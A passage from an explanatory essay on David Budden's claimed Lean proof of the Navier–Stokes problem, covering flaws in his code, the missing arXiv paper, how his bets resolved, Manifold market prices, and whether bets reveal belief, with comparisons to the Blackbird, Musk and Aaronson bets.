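A function of one number cannot depend on both place and time. The flow never changes if the number is a position, and the fluid moves the same way everywhere if it is a time.

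Adding time as a second input would not have rescued the definition. In one dimension, the condition that the fluid is incompressible becomes

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0,$$

so the velocity must be the same at every point. The term *u* ∂*u*/∂*x*, which corresponds to the squeezing effect in the real problem, is then always zero. Friction disappears too, because no part of the fluid moves faster than any other. Without an outside force, all that remains is

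$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}.$$

If the pressure is the same everywhere, the fluid keeps moving at its starting speed forever. This is a smooth solution that is easy to write down. A proof that used such a definition would have no bearing on the Navier–Stokes problem, even if it compiled.

The commenter wrote "I guess" when identifying the file, so the error might be in another piece of Budden's code. It is also unclear whether `ns-lite.lean` was the code from the first day. Glazer mentioned the file as a case where people stopped checking once they found an axiom, which fits Rute's description of the early files. By 2 January, Tomas Skrivan understood that Budden was using LeanDojo's statement of the problem, which has its own definition of a solution. Budden may have changed his target in the meantime, or `ns-lite.lean` may have been a simplified trial,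 as its name suggests.

### The file that compiled

Budden's use of Lean improved. Rute wrote that Budden seemed to have learned to use it correctly "after coaching from Elliot [Glazer]". Olšák said on 2 January that Budden had since shown he could produce a file that compiles. He added that even Budden described its contents as just some basic results, so Budden was not presenting it as the solution. Olšák did not know enough about the subject to judge how meaningful the results were or how hard they had been to write in Lean.

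Rute called the file "quite incomplete" and thought that it used the sup norm where Budden meant the L² norm. Both norms measure size. For a single velocity with components *a*, *b* and *c*, the L² norm is the ordinary length, √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²), while the sup norm is the largest component, ignoring signs. The velocity (1, 2, 2) has an L² norm of 3 and a sup norm of 2. Lean's library uses the sup norm by default for a plain list of three numbers, so it is easy to use by accident. The two norms never differ by more than a factor of √3, so a proof that the speed stays finite would still hold with the wrong norm, though an exact formula for the energy would be incorrect.

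The same two names have another meaning when they describe a whole flow. The L² norm then measures the total energy, and the sup norm is the highest speed anywhere in the fluid. Confusing these would be much more serious. Without an outside force, friction can only drain energy from the fluid, so the total energy stays bounded. The highest speed need not, because the energy can gather in a smaller and smaller region. For example, if fluid moves at speed *V* in a region of volume 1/*V*², its energy is proportional to

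$$V^2\times\frac{1}{V^2}=1,$$

however large *V* becomes. Whether a real flow can concentrate like this is the difficulty in the Navier–Stokes problem, and anyone who silently swapped one norm for the other would have assumed the answer. Rute did not say which confusion he meant. The first is more likely, since it is a common slip in Lean.

The screenshot came after this file and showed many errors that Budden was still trying to fix. The number of errors is a poor measure of how close he was, because one outdated definition can produce dozens of errors, and fixing a single error may require the hardest step of a proof.

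Rute concluded that Budden had "never had anything remotely resembling a working Lean proof". He based this mostly on Budden's remarks about writing all the code at the last minute, and partly on how simple the published code was. This is good evidence about what Budden had made public. He may have kept further work to himself, but nobody in the thread reported seeing any.

### Budden's explanation for the delays

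Budden blamed Lean, particularly its library mathlib, in the post that Eric Wieser quoted on 5 January. Budden probably wrote it after Rute's summary two days earlier, because Rute called the screenshot the last anyone had heard from him.

According to Rute, one of Budden's main complaints was that his own copy of Lean was incompatible with the version on the web, although both version numbers began with 4. Under a common convention, versions that start with the same number should be compatible, but Wieser pointed out that Lean does not explicitly promise this. He first wondered whether Budden had exactly the same version in both places, but the errors suggested to him that he did not. They came from a change to `WithLp`, the part of mathlib that attaches a particular norm to a list of numbers, and that change was already more than one release old.

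This is a real problem for Lean users, because Mathlib changes often and correct code can stop compiling with a newer version. Olšák also granted that Lean is much less convenient for differential equations than ordinary computer algebra systems, but he would have expected a system able to solve a Millennium problem to cope with this too.

Budden could have made the version problem easier to solve. Glazer had encouraged him to make his code work in Lean's web editor, where anyone could check it. Rute complained that Budden never explained how he had installed Lean, which version he had, or whether he was using Lake, the tool that manages Lean projects. Budden posted single files instead of a complete project with a Lake file, which would have specified the versions to install.

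The version problem could account for many of the errors in the screenshot, but not for circular assumptions or for the missing parts of the file that did compile. It also does not explain why there was no paper. The quoted term of the $10,000 bet required an upload to arXiv and did not mention Lean, so Budden could have uploaded an ordinary written proof while he was still fixing his code. He may have wanted Lean to confirm the argument first, but he is not known to have said so.

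### Did a paper reach arXiv?

The best evidence that Budden's paper did not appear on arXiv is Buzzard's complaint, on the morning of 3 January, that the forum was discussing whether "a non-existing arxiv paper" could satisfy the conditions of a bet. Nobody corrected him. Olšák had written the day before that Budden had not published any large proof, only the occasional snippet.

Buzzard made his remark in passing and did not say whether he had searched arXiv. A search would not have shown him a paper that the moderators were holding back. Timothy Chow worried about what would happen if the moderators rejected a paper, but he did not report that Budden had submitted one.

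There is no known report of a later paper either. The archived thread contains no news of one up to its last message on 12 January, and the archive's copy was last updated on 28 February. A paper that Budden first uploaded in 2026 would have been too late for the $10,000 bet. Only a paper submitted in December 2025 that arXiv held and posted later could still change the result. Such a paper would normally carry its original submission date, so it would be easy to recognise.

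### What happened to the bets

Budden lost the $10,000 bet if he had uploaded nothing by the end of 2025, whether or not his mathematics was right and without any need for a decision from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The deadline passed, but it is unclear from the record whether he conceded or paid.

Budden's post about Lean is the closest thing to a comment from him after the deadline. In the part that Wieser quoted, he said he meant to finish but did not mention a bet, so he was neither conceding nor asking his counterparty for more time. He is not known to have disputed the result, nor is the counterparty known to have claimed victory, though even the counterparty's name is uncertain.

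Marcus Hutter's and Isaac King's bets may not have ended at the same time. If they accepted the $10,000 bet, together or separately, they won when Budden missed the upload deadline. If either of them agreed to other terms, such as a later date or a finished Lean proof, that bet may have continued into 2026. Neither is known to have said publicly that he won, agreed to an extension or received any money.

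Since the condition for the $1,000 charity donation is unknown, there is no way to tell whether anyone met it. No charity is known to have received the money.

| Bet or offer | Had the deadline passed by January 2026? | Did Budden concede or ask for more time? | Did the other side claim victory? | Did anyone pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, counterparty unconfirmed | Yes | No record | No record | No record |
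| Marcus Hutter | Yes, if this was the $10,000 bet | No record | No record | No record |
| Isaac King | Yes, if he had the same terms | No record | No record | No record |
| $1,000 charity donation | Unknown | No record | Does not apply, unless it was a bet | No record |

Budden may have paid despite the lack of a record. He and Hutter had written papers together, and they could have settled the bet privately by bank transfer or agreed to postpone or cancel it. A message from either of them, or a receipt, would show what happened.

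### OpenAI's proof of September 2026

OpenAI solved the problem eight months after the upload deadline. It released its proof of C and D on 8 September 2026, as both a written argument and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine reported that the company's mathematicians had directed 10,000 AI agents running on a model that was not publicly available.

In the proof, a smooth force moves a fluid that starts at rest until the flow breaks down. The fluid's energy stays finite throughout, according to a passage from OpenAI that a user posted in the Tildes forum discussion *OpenAI solved the Navier Stokes Millennium Prize problem*.

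It is easy to see why this leaves A and B, the statements without a force, undecided. If one takes OpenAI's example and removes the force, what remains is a fluid at rest with nothing to move it. Its velocity is zero everywhere and stays zero:

$$u(x,t)=0\quad\text{for every place } x \text{ and every time } t.$$

The breakdown in OpenAI's example depends entirely on the force, so the example cannot be a counterexample to A or B. It doesn't support them either, because they cover every smooth starting flow, not just a fluid at rest.

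Whether OpenAI's proof supports Budden's claim depends on which statement he meant, which is uncertain. If he meant that flows always stay smooth, as Tim Freeman thought, OpenAI's result neither confirms nor refutes him. If he meant that a flow can break down with an outside force, his conclusion was right, but that doesn't show that his proof was. If he meant that a flow can break down without a force, he claimed more than OpenAI proved.

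None of these cases changes the result of the $10,000 bet. Budden bet that he would upload a solution himself during 2025, so a proof that a company released in 2026 could not win it for him.

The new proof would have affected the bets only if Budden had uploaded a serious paper in time and was still waiting for Clay's decision, and as far as anyone knows, there was no such paper. Suppose there had been one, and it had proved A. Clay asks for a proof of only one of the four statements, and OpenAI had now supplied proofs of two. If Clay awarded the prize for those, it might never have had a reason to rule on a paper about A, and the bettors would have had to decide how to treat a correct solution that Clay had not recognised.

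Clay cautiously welcomed OpenAI's proof on 11 September but did not award a prize. Because of the two-year wait after publication, an award could hardly come before September 2028, even if the institute counted OpenAI's own release as publication. Clay's statement also did not meet the condition that it recognise Budden's paper.

Budden, Hutter and King are not known to have commented on the bets after OpenAI's announcement. Any comment they did make could show whether they considered the matter settled.

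## What did the bets show about the claim?

On 24 December 2025, a week before the upload deadline, traders on Manifold gave Budden about a 2% chance of producing a valid proof. They were betting play money on six possible outcomes in the market *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*. A share in an outcome pays one unit if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.35 corresponds to a probability of 35%.

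| Outcome | Price | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| No proof, or it doesn't compile | 35% | Budden publishes no complete Lean proof that compiles by the end of January 2026; teasers and partial snippets don't count |
| Incomplete proof | 31% | The proof compiles but relies on `sorry`, an unproved axiom or another placeholder |
| Wrong problem | 24% | The proof compiles but states a trivial, different or already solved problem |
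| Mathematical error or other issue | 6% | The proof fails in a way that no other category covers |
| Lean bug | 3% | A fault in Lean itself makes the proof invalid |
| Validated as correct | 2% | The mathematical community accepts the proof |

The prices add up to 101% because of rounding. The last five outcomes total 66%, so traders thought it more likely than not that Budden would release something that compiled. A valid proof accounts for only 2 of those 66 points, so traders gave a file that compiled about a 3% chance of being right.

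The exact figure of 2% deserves little weight. A trader sure that the proof would fail had to stake 98 units to win 2 and wait until February, so traders had little reason to push the figure lower. The market was also small, with 18 traders. Another of Simon74fe's questions, on whether Kamala Harris would debate Donald Trump in 2024, drew 342, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. The Budden page also shows a figure of 2,400 units, probably the amount traded. For comparison, Manifold gives users 1,000 units for referring one new member.

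The low price on Budden's question mostly reflected traders' judgement of his proof, rather than a belief that the Navier–Stokes problem was hopeless. On 16 December, Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* had a price of 22% for a solution from DeepMind's team with Javier Gómez-Serrano. That team had about a year longer than Budden, so the two prices aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large, and Simon74fe had promised to extend the Budden question if a proof was still under serious review.

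### Which failure came first?

The prices for an incomplete proof and for the wrong problem are hard to interpret separately, because one file could have both faults. In that case, Simon74fe gave precedence to the wrong problem, provided somebody had checked the file's problem statement, because someone who states the wrong problem hasn't even attempted the real challenge.

The same flawed file could therefore count as either failure, depending on whether someone read its definitions. Traders choosing between the two had to predict how closely other people would check the file as well as what Budden would write. The combined price of the two outcomes, 55%, is more useful. It was the traders' estimate of the chance that he would release a file that compiled but had one of these faults.

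How Simon74fe resolved the question is unknown. "No proof" fits the rules best, because Budden's one file that compiled contained only basic results, and he is not known to have released a complete proof by the end of January. If it was resolved that way, the traders had picked the right outcome as the most likely one, but they still overestimated Budden a little by giving him a 65% chance of getting further.

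The traders also knew about the real-money bets, since the question's description mentioned Marcus Hutter and Isaac King. Anyone who thought Budden's willingness to bet was a good sign could have bought shares in a valid proof, but the price stayed at about 2%.

### How much belief does a stake show?

The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", reasoning that people who bet on things they don't believe will lose money, while people who only talk won't. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, disputed the phrase in a post excerpted in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. Bryan Caplan, another economist, defended Tabarrok's idea in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, where he called bets a very good way to discover what people really think.

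This works less well if the bet brings its maker something besides the chance of winning. Suppose Budden risks a stake *S* at even odds, has a probability *p* of winning, and gets publicity worth *V* whether he wins or loses. On average he gains

$$pS-(1-p)S+V=(2p-1)S+V.$$

This is positive, and the bet pays, when

$$p>\frac12-\frac{V}{2S}.$$

Without publicity, Budden needs a chance of winning above one half to expect a profit. If his stake *S* is $45,000 and the publicity is worth *V* = $30,000, the threshold falls to 1/2 − 1/3, or one in six. The $30,000 is invented for illustration, and the $45,000 is the unverified total, treated here as entirely Budden's own stake. With the documented $10,000 as the stake, publicity worth $10,000 would lower the threshold to zero, so even someone certain to lose would break even.

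The odds matter as well, and nobody has documented them. If Budden risks *S* to win a different amount *W*, the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{S-V}{S+W}.$$

If he risked $45,000 to win only $5,000, he would need to be more than 90% sure of winning to expect to come out ahead, or more than 30% sure if the publicity were worth the same hypothetical $30,000. A bet on those terms would be a much stronger sign of confidence than one at even odds, while a bet at odds in his favor would be a weaker sign.

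People sometimes make bets to get attention. The investor Balaji Srinivasan settled a $1 million bet about Bitcoin before it was due and gave away a total of $1.5 million, including $500,000 to his counterparty. According to EZ, in *Balaji Forfeits $1M BTC Bet, Donates Additional $500k to Support Bitcoin Development*, he said he wanted to send "a provably costly signal" that something was wrong in the economy. He may have believed that, but he had bet on a different claim. Similarly, a bet on a proof could show that someone badly wants people to look at it without showing that they think every step is right.

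A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objected that bets lose their force as arguments once everyone knows that people make them to persuade. Another replied that, all else equal, people with stronger beliefs are still willing to bet more. The formula supports both points. Publicity lowers the chance of winning that a bettor needs, but that chance stays above zero as long as the publicity is worth less than the stake.

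### The case that Budden was sincere

The publicity explanation has weaknesses. *V* should include only the extra attention the bet brought, and Budden's claim to have solved a Millennium problem would have attracted plenty without a bet. Nobody has measured how much the bet added. He may have gained very little from it, in which case the threshold stays close to one half at even odds.

Losing in public also has a cost. If a loss does damage worth *L* to Budden's reputation, the threshold at even odds rises to

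$$p>\frac{S+L-V}{2S+L}.$$

With the earlier figures and an *L* of $30,000, also invented, he would need a more than 37.5% chance of winning, instead of one in six. The damage could easily be larger for a researcher betting against a former co-author, as Budden did with Hutter.

Smith's own objection to Tabarrok doesn't apply well here either. Smith argued that a bet may be a hedge, so one has to look at everything the person stands to gain or lose. A vineyard owner, for example, might bet on a bad harvest without expecting one, to offset the loss if it comes. But a correct proof would have brought Budden a million-dollar prize and fame as well as his winnings. His bet therefore added to his existing stake in the proof, whereas a hedge would have required betting against it.

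Smith and the economist Tyler Cowen went further, in Caplan's summary, and held that "bets reveal personality traits and public posturing" while portfolios reveal beliefs. Caplan answered in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that they should then be able to infer a random person's beliefs from that person's investments. This is a fair reply for a claim like Budden's, because no ordinary investment pays out if one particular proof is correct. Dourado noted in *Some points on betting* that everyone in the dispute accepted Cowen's point that much of what people own can't be traded. Reputation is a good example, and Budden's bets could gain him publicity or lose him standing.

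Budden's behavior around the deadline also bears on his sincerity. Clay's recognition had no known deadline, so he could have uploaded a respectable-looking paper in December and left the $10,000 bet unresolved for years. Someone who only wanted attention had good reason to do this. Budden apparently didn't, and on 5 January, when finishing could no longer win him the bet, he was still saying that he meant to finish.

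But the missing upload casts some doubt on his claim. If he had a written solution that he trusted, uploading it would have taken almost no effort and kept him from losing. He may have been waiting for Lean to confirm the argument, or expected to finish in time and failed. Either explanation fits an honest belief that he could solve the problem, but not a finished solution that he was ready to show.

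Even if Budden was completely sincere, his bets would be only weak evidence that the proof was correct, because people often believe in proofs that turn out to be wrong. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer gives a claim a 1% chance of being correct before hearing of any bet, and people with correct proofs are twice as likely to bet on them as people with wrong ones. The bet then changes the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. A bet would make a large difference only if people who are sincerely mistaken very rarely bet, and there is no reason to think that is so.

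### What the other side stood to gain

Hutter and King needed much less confidence in their own judgement. Take a counterparty who gives the claim a 2% chance, as the Manifold traders did, and bets $10,000 at even odds. If payment is certain, the bet is worth

$$0.98\times\$10{,}000-0.02\times\$10{,}000=\$9{,}600.$$

If Budden would pay a lost bet only with probability *q*, the first term falls to 0.98 × *q* × $10,000. The second term stays the same, assuming the counterparty would pay if they lost. The table also shows the bet's value if the counterparty had to risk $50,000 to win the $10,000. The values of *q* are examples, not estimates of how likely Budden would be to pay.

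| Chance of payment after a win | Value at even odds | Value when risking $50,000 to win $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9,600 | $8,800 |
| 75% | $7,150 | $6,350 |
| 50% | $4,700 | $3,900 |
| 10% | $780 | −$20 |

At even odds, the bet is worth taking if the chance of payment is above roughly 2%. Almost any skeptic who didn't mind the trouble should have accepted, so Hutter and King's acceptance shows only that they thought the claim was probably wrong. Accepting the longer odds would have shown more, since that bet makes sense only for someone who gives the claim less than a one-in-six chance.

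Doubt about payment also makes a bet weaker evidence of the claimant's belief, because a person who doesn't expect to pay isn't risking the stake, however large it is. Written terms, witnesses and money held by a third party matter for this reason, but for Budden's bets, the only one of these known is the wording that Timothy Chow quoted.

A $10,000 bet from 2021 had more of these arrangements. Derek Muller, who runs the YouTube channel Veritasium, had driven a wind-powered vehicle called Blackbird and concluded that it could travel directly downwind faster than the wind. Alexander Kusenko, a physicist at UCLA, thought this violated the conservation of energy and that gusts had misled Muller. The two signed an agreement, and Veritasium's *A Physics Prof Bet Me $10,000 I'm Wrong* names Bill Nye, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Sean Carroll as witnesses. Vice's *A Physicist and a YouTuber Made a $10,000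 Bet* reports that a model working on the same principle would be sufficient evidence, so they didn't have to wait for perfect weather and a long track.

Kusenko, a qualified expert who was evidently sincere, bet $10,000 on a question in his own subject, got it wrong and lost. He was so sure of the physics that he didn't negotiate the stake, and he told Vice, "I am not risking anything." Xyla Foxlin, another YouTuber, built a small cart that kept gaining speed on a treadmill. Vice's *Science YouTuber Wins $10,000 Bet With Physicist* reported Muller's announcement that Kusenko had conceded and transferred the money.

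The agreement settled who owed the money, but Kusenko still maintained that Blackbird could beat the wind only slightly and for short periods. ScienceAlert quoted Muller calling the resolution "not as clean as I'd hoped". Rick Cavallaro, who built Blackbird, offered Kusenko a second $10,000 bet.

The podcaster Sam Harris has described a much less formal bet with Elon Musk early in the Covid pandemic. By his account, Musk staked $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would not see 35,000 cases. Mediaite's *Sam Harris Says Elon Musk Reneged on $1 Million Bet* quotes Harris as writing that the money was to go to charity and that the terms reflected Musk's near certainty. At those odds, Musk would have needed to be more than 99.9% sure of winning to expect to come out ahead.

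Harris says that a few weeks later he texted Musk that deaths alone had reached 35,000, and that Musk never answered. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk bet me $1 million*, reports that Musk's representatives did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the bet went unsettled even though the numbers were clear. Budden's $10,000 bet also had a clear first condition, the upload, but neither side has said publicly what happened after he missed it.

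### Should mathematicians have engaged?

Most of the mathematicians who discussed Budden's claim on the Lean forum wanted to see a proof before giving it any more time. In the Zulip Chat Archive thread, Kevin Buzzard wrote that there was no Lean code, "so there is no story as far as this forum goes". Alex Kontorovich ignored journalists' requests about such claims and hoped this one would go away on its own. Eric Wieser also said at first that there was nothing to discuss without the promised file, but later pointed out that anyone who engaged at the right time could make money.

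Others worried about leaving the public discussion to social media. Eric Vergo warned that problems people hope will go away tend to do serious damage when they don't, although he thought the community had handled this one well by asking for files and pointing out their flaws. Artie Khovanov suggested that respected members of the community could brief journalists off the record, which would have given reporters an expert opinion without drawing mathematicians into a public quarrel.

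The fact that Buzzard and Kontorovich didn't bet is weak evidence of what they thought of the claim. According to an essay on Econlib, an economics website, people treat a refusal to bet as a sign of insincerity, when it may come from politeness or kindness. The simplest explanation here is that the two preferred to spend their time on other things. Buzzard, at least, had made his opinion clear without betting.

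The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had faced a similar choice in 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a claimed proof of P ≠ NP. The P versus NP question, another Millennium problem, asks whether some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money if Deolalikar won the Clay prize. This wasn't quite a bet, as the title of Healthy Algorithms' *Aaronson’s non-bet of non-confidence in P≠NP* (2010) suggests, because Aaronson won nothing if the proof failed. If he had given Deolalikar a 2% chance of winning the prize, his expected loss would have been $4,000.

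Deolalikar had at least released a manuscript, which Aaronson, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*, called well written and thought might contain useful new ideas. Aaronson later regretted leading with money, and in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* he apologised for not stating his reasons for doubt first. I think he was right to apologise, because other people can check a reason and it may help the author fix the proof, whereas putting up $200,000 shows only how confident Aaronson was.

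Some readers also found the offer nasty, so Aaronson set a closing date of 1 January 2019. He explained in *The ethics of scientific betting* that he was betting against a specific claim, "not against a person for all eternity". His deadline left more than eight years for corrections, refereeing and Clay's procedure, while Budden's $10,000 bet gave Budden only until the end of 2025 to upload his paper.

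Chow had ethical doubts too when he proposed a $1 million bet against Budden on 2 January. But on 3 January he suggested that the publicity around Budden could help get common standards written for checking Lean proofs, and that the bet could help pay for them. Jason Rute had been calling for such standards, mainly for lesser theorems that few people would examine. Chow thought he could find someone to put the other side's money in escrow, where a neutral party would hold it until the result was known.

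A bet that large would have been a better test of belief. With publicity still worth the invented $30,000, the threshold at even odds would be

$$\frac12-\frac{\$30{,}000}{\$2{,}000{,}000}=48.5\%,$$

so the attention would hardly matter. Chow's plan offered Budden extra publicity, which would have lowered the threshold somewhat. A refusal, on the other hand, would have shown very little. Most people would turn down an even bet of $1 million on something they were 90% sure of, because they couldn't accept a one-in-ten chance of such a loss.

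Chow mentioned escrow only for the other side's stake, but Budden's would have had to go into escrow too to secure both sides of the bet. Chow's plan also had a conflict of interest that nobody in the thread raised. The Lean community would get its funding only if Budden lost, yet its members were the people best able to judge his proof. They might have judged it fairly, but Budden would have had good grounds to object to them as referees, so the bet would have needed experts with no share in the winnings.
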